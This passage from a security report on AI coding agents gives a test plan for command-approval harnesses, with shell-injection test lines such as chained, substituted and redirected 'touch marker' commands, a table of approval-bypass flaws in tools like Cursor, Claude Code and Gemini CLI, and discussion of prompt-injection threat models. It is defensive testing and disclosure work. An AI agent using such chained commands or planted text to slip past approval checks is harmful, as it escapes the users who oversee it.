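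To test the command tool, the developer approves only `echo` and requires confirmation for every other command. The hidden command, `touch marker`, creates an empty file named `marker`, so the developer can check for that file to see whether the command ran.

| Command line | Expected result | After a repair, also test |
|---|---|---|
| `echo hello` | The harness runs it without asking | Ordinary text with quotation marks |
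| `echo hello; touch marker` | It asks about the whole line | `&&`, a pipe or a line break in place of the semicolon |
| `echo "$(touch marker)"` | It asks | Backticks, with and without quotation marks |
| `echo hello > marker` | It asks | Adding to an existing file, and writing through a link |
| `touch marker # echo` | It asks | The approved word in other positions |
| A second approved program, with an option that writes a file | It asks | Shortened and combined spellings of the option |

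Before using an attack line as a test, a tester should run it in an ordinary shell on the same machine to confirm that it creates the file it is meant to create. Otherwise, a harness may seem to have blocked an attack that would never have worked. Li prepared 1,007 attack lines from templates and excluded 39 that had no prohibited effect.

The last column matters because developers often repair the reported case and miss a similar one. Lee and colleagues tested nine groups of special characters that Bash recognises, and two agents handled eight correctly but missed the ninth, line breaks. Copilot's protection of sensitive files also needed several repairs. Li had the same problem with ShellPlan, a checker he built to run approved commands without a shell. A first audit found 8 security faults, and a second, on a later version, found 6 more. In the third round, none of 21 attacks succeeded,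 but one unusual arrangement of links still got past a check.

The test plan should also include ordinary tasks, because a tool that refuses every request would pass every attack test. In Zhu and colleagues' trials, blocking network access cut the success rate of attacks from 57.1 to 0.8 per cent, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 24.5 percentage points.

### From report to repair

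Nine of the flaws in the earlier sections have published dates for both the report and the repair.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: set-up command ran before the trust question | 20 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Code: project settings approved MCP servers | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 19 |
| Amazon Q: MCP servers started from a project file | 20 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 22 |
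| Cursor: new MCP settings file (CurXecute) | 7 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 22 |
| Gemini CLI: only the first command checked | 27 June 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 28 |
| OpenCode: sign-in address run as a command | 29 August 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 30 |
| Antigravity: search pattern read as an option | 7 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 52 |
| Cursor: shell built-ins ran without approval | 11 August 2025 | January 2026 | 143 to 173 |
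| Anthropic's Git server: value read as an option | 6 July 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 164 |

The median is 28 days, but the dates don't all mark the same event. For CurXecute, the table lists the release date of version 1.3, which was three weeks after Cursor merged the patch. For the Git server, it lists the date Anthropic committed the fix.

Much of the delay in fixing a reported flaw can come before anyone starts on a repair. Anthropic took 66 days to accept the report about its Git server, and Google took 17 days to accept the one about Antigravity. A vendor can shorten this stage by having someone reproduce each report before closing it.

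A quick repair is also not necessarily a good one. The sample is small and contains only published flaws, so it can't be used to rank vendors.

### What a vendor owes its users

Users first need a stated threat model, so that they know which attacks the product is meant to stop and which they have to handle themselves. The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin had to define one when it added a category for coding agents in 2026. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), an entry had to attack the agent through content such as a web page or a repository, during a common use of the product. The rules excluded attacks that made the model misbehave without crossing a security boundary, and attacks that worked only in a mode without permission checks. Researchers demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor under these rules.

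Some vendors define their responsibility more narrowly. Lee and colleagues say that vendors classed some of the flaws the team reported as intended behaviour, largely because a user's request, such as asking the agent to search the web, triggers the attack. Other vendors have said that a malicious MCP server is outside their threat model, or that the user consented by trusting the project.

Vendors can reasonably decline some reports, because no patch can guarantee that a model never follows planted text, and a user who turns off every check has accepted a risk. But searching the web and opening a repository are normal uses of a coding agent, so a vendor can't reasonably exclude every attack that begins with one. It is fairer to judge a report by whether the attack crossed a limit that the product claims to enforce. If an agent is supposed to ask for approval before it writes outside the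 workspace, a way to bypass that approval is a vulnerability, even if the user requested the web search that began the attack.

A vendor that leaves a risk in place should at least explain it where users will see it. BeyondMachines reports that Anthropic responded to IDEsaster with documentation and security warnings for Claude Code instead of code changes. This helps users who read the warnings but leaves others exposed.

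After a repair, the vendor should publish an advisory that lists the affected versions, the first safe version, what an attacker needs, and what to do if updating isn't possible. A CVE number lets automatic scanners find old copies, which is why silent repairs such as OpenCode's are a problem. An advisory can inform attackers too, but they can already work out what changed in an open-source program by comparing its old and new versions, which most users will not do. Withholding technical details for a fixed period, as Li is doing, gives users time to update without hiding that a flaw exists.

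Automatic updates protect people who never read advisories. The harness has to verify each update, as it does with plugins. Organisations that approve versions by hand still need the advisory to know which updates are urgent.

Updates also stop when a project ends. The developers of Roo Code and Continue had archived both projects before Li reported his findings, so users should not expect fixes. Continue's command check had done best in Adversa AI's tests a few months earlier. Users of an archived agent should switch to one that is still maintained, and developers can help by displaying a notice in the last version.

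### What is known of real attacks

Researchers demonstrated nearly all the flaws in these studies. The confirmed attacks are fewer and mostly simpler. They include the unauthorised Cline release, the fake recruiters who persuaded developers to trust a malicious project, and the npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks.

The small number is weak evidence that attacks are rare. An agent that reads a key and opens a web page leaves much the same traces as one doing its job, and a vendor may never see what happened on a developer's machine. Different researchers also keep finding the same flaws, so attackers can find them too. At Pwn2Own, several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendor already knew about. The same was true of two or three of Lee and colleagues' 15 findings (the paper's text and table differ).

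Teams can log every tool call, approval and network request where the agent can't change the records. When an advisory appears, they can search the log for signs that someone used the flaw against them before it was fixed.
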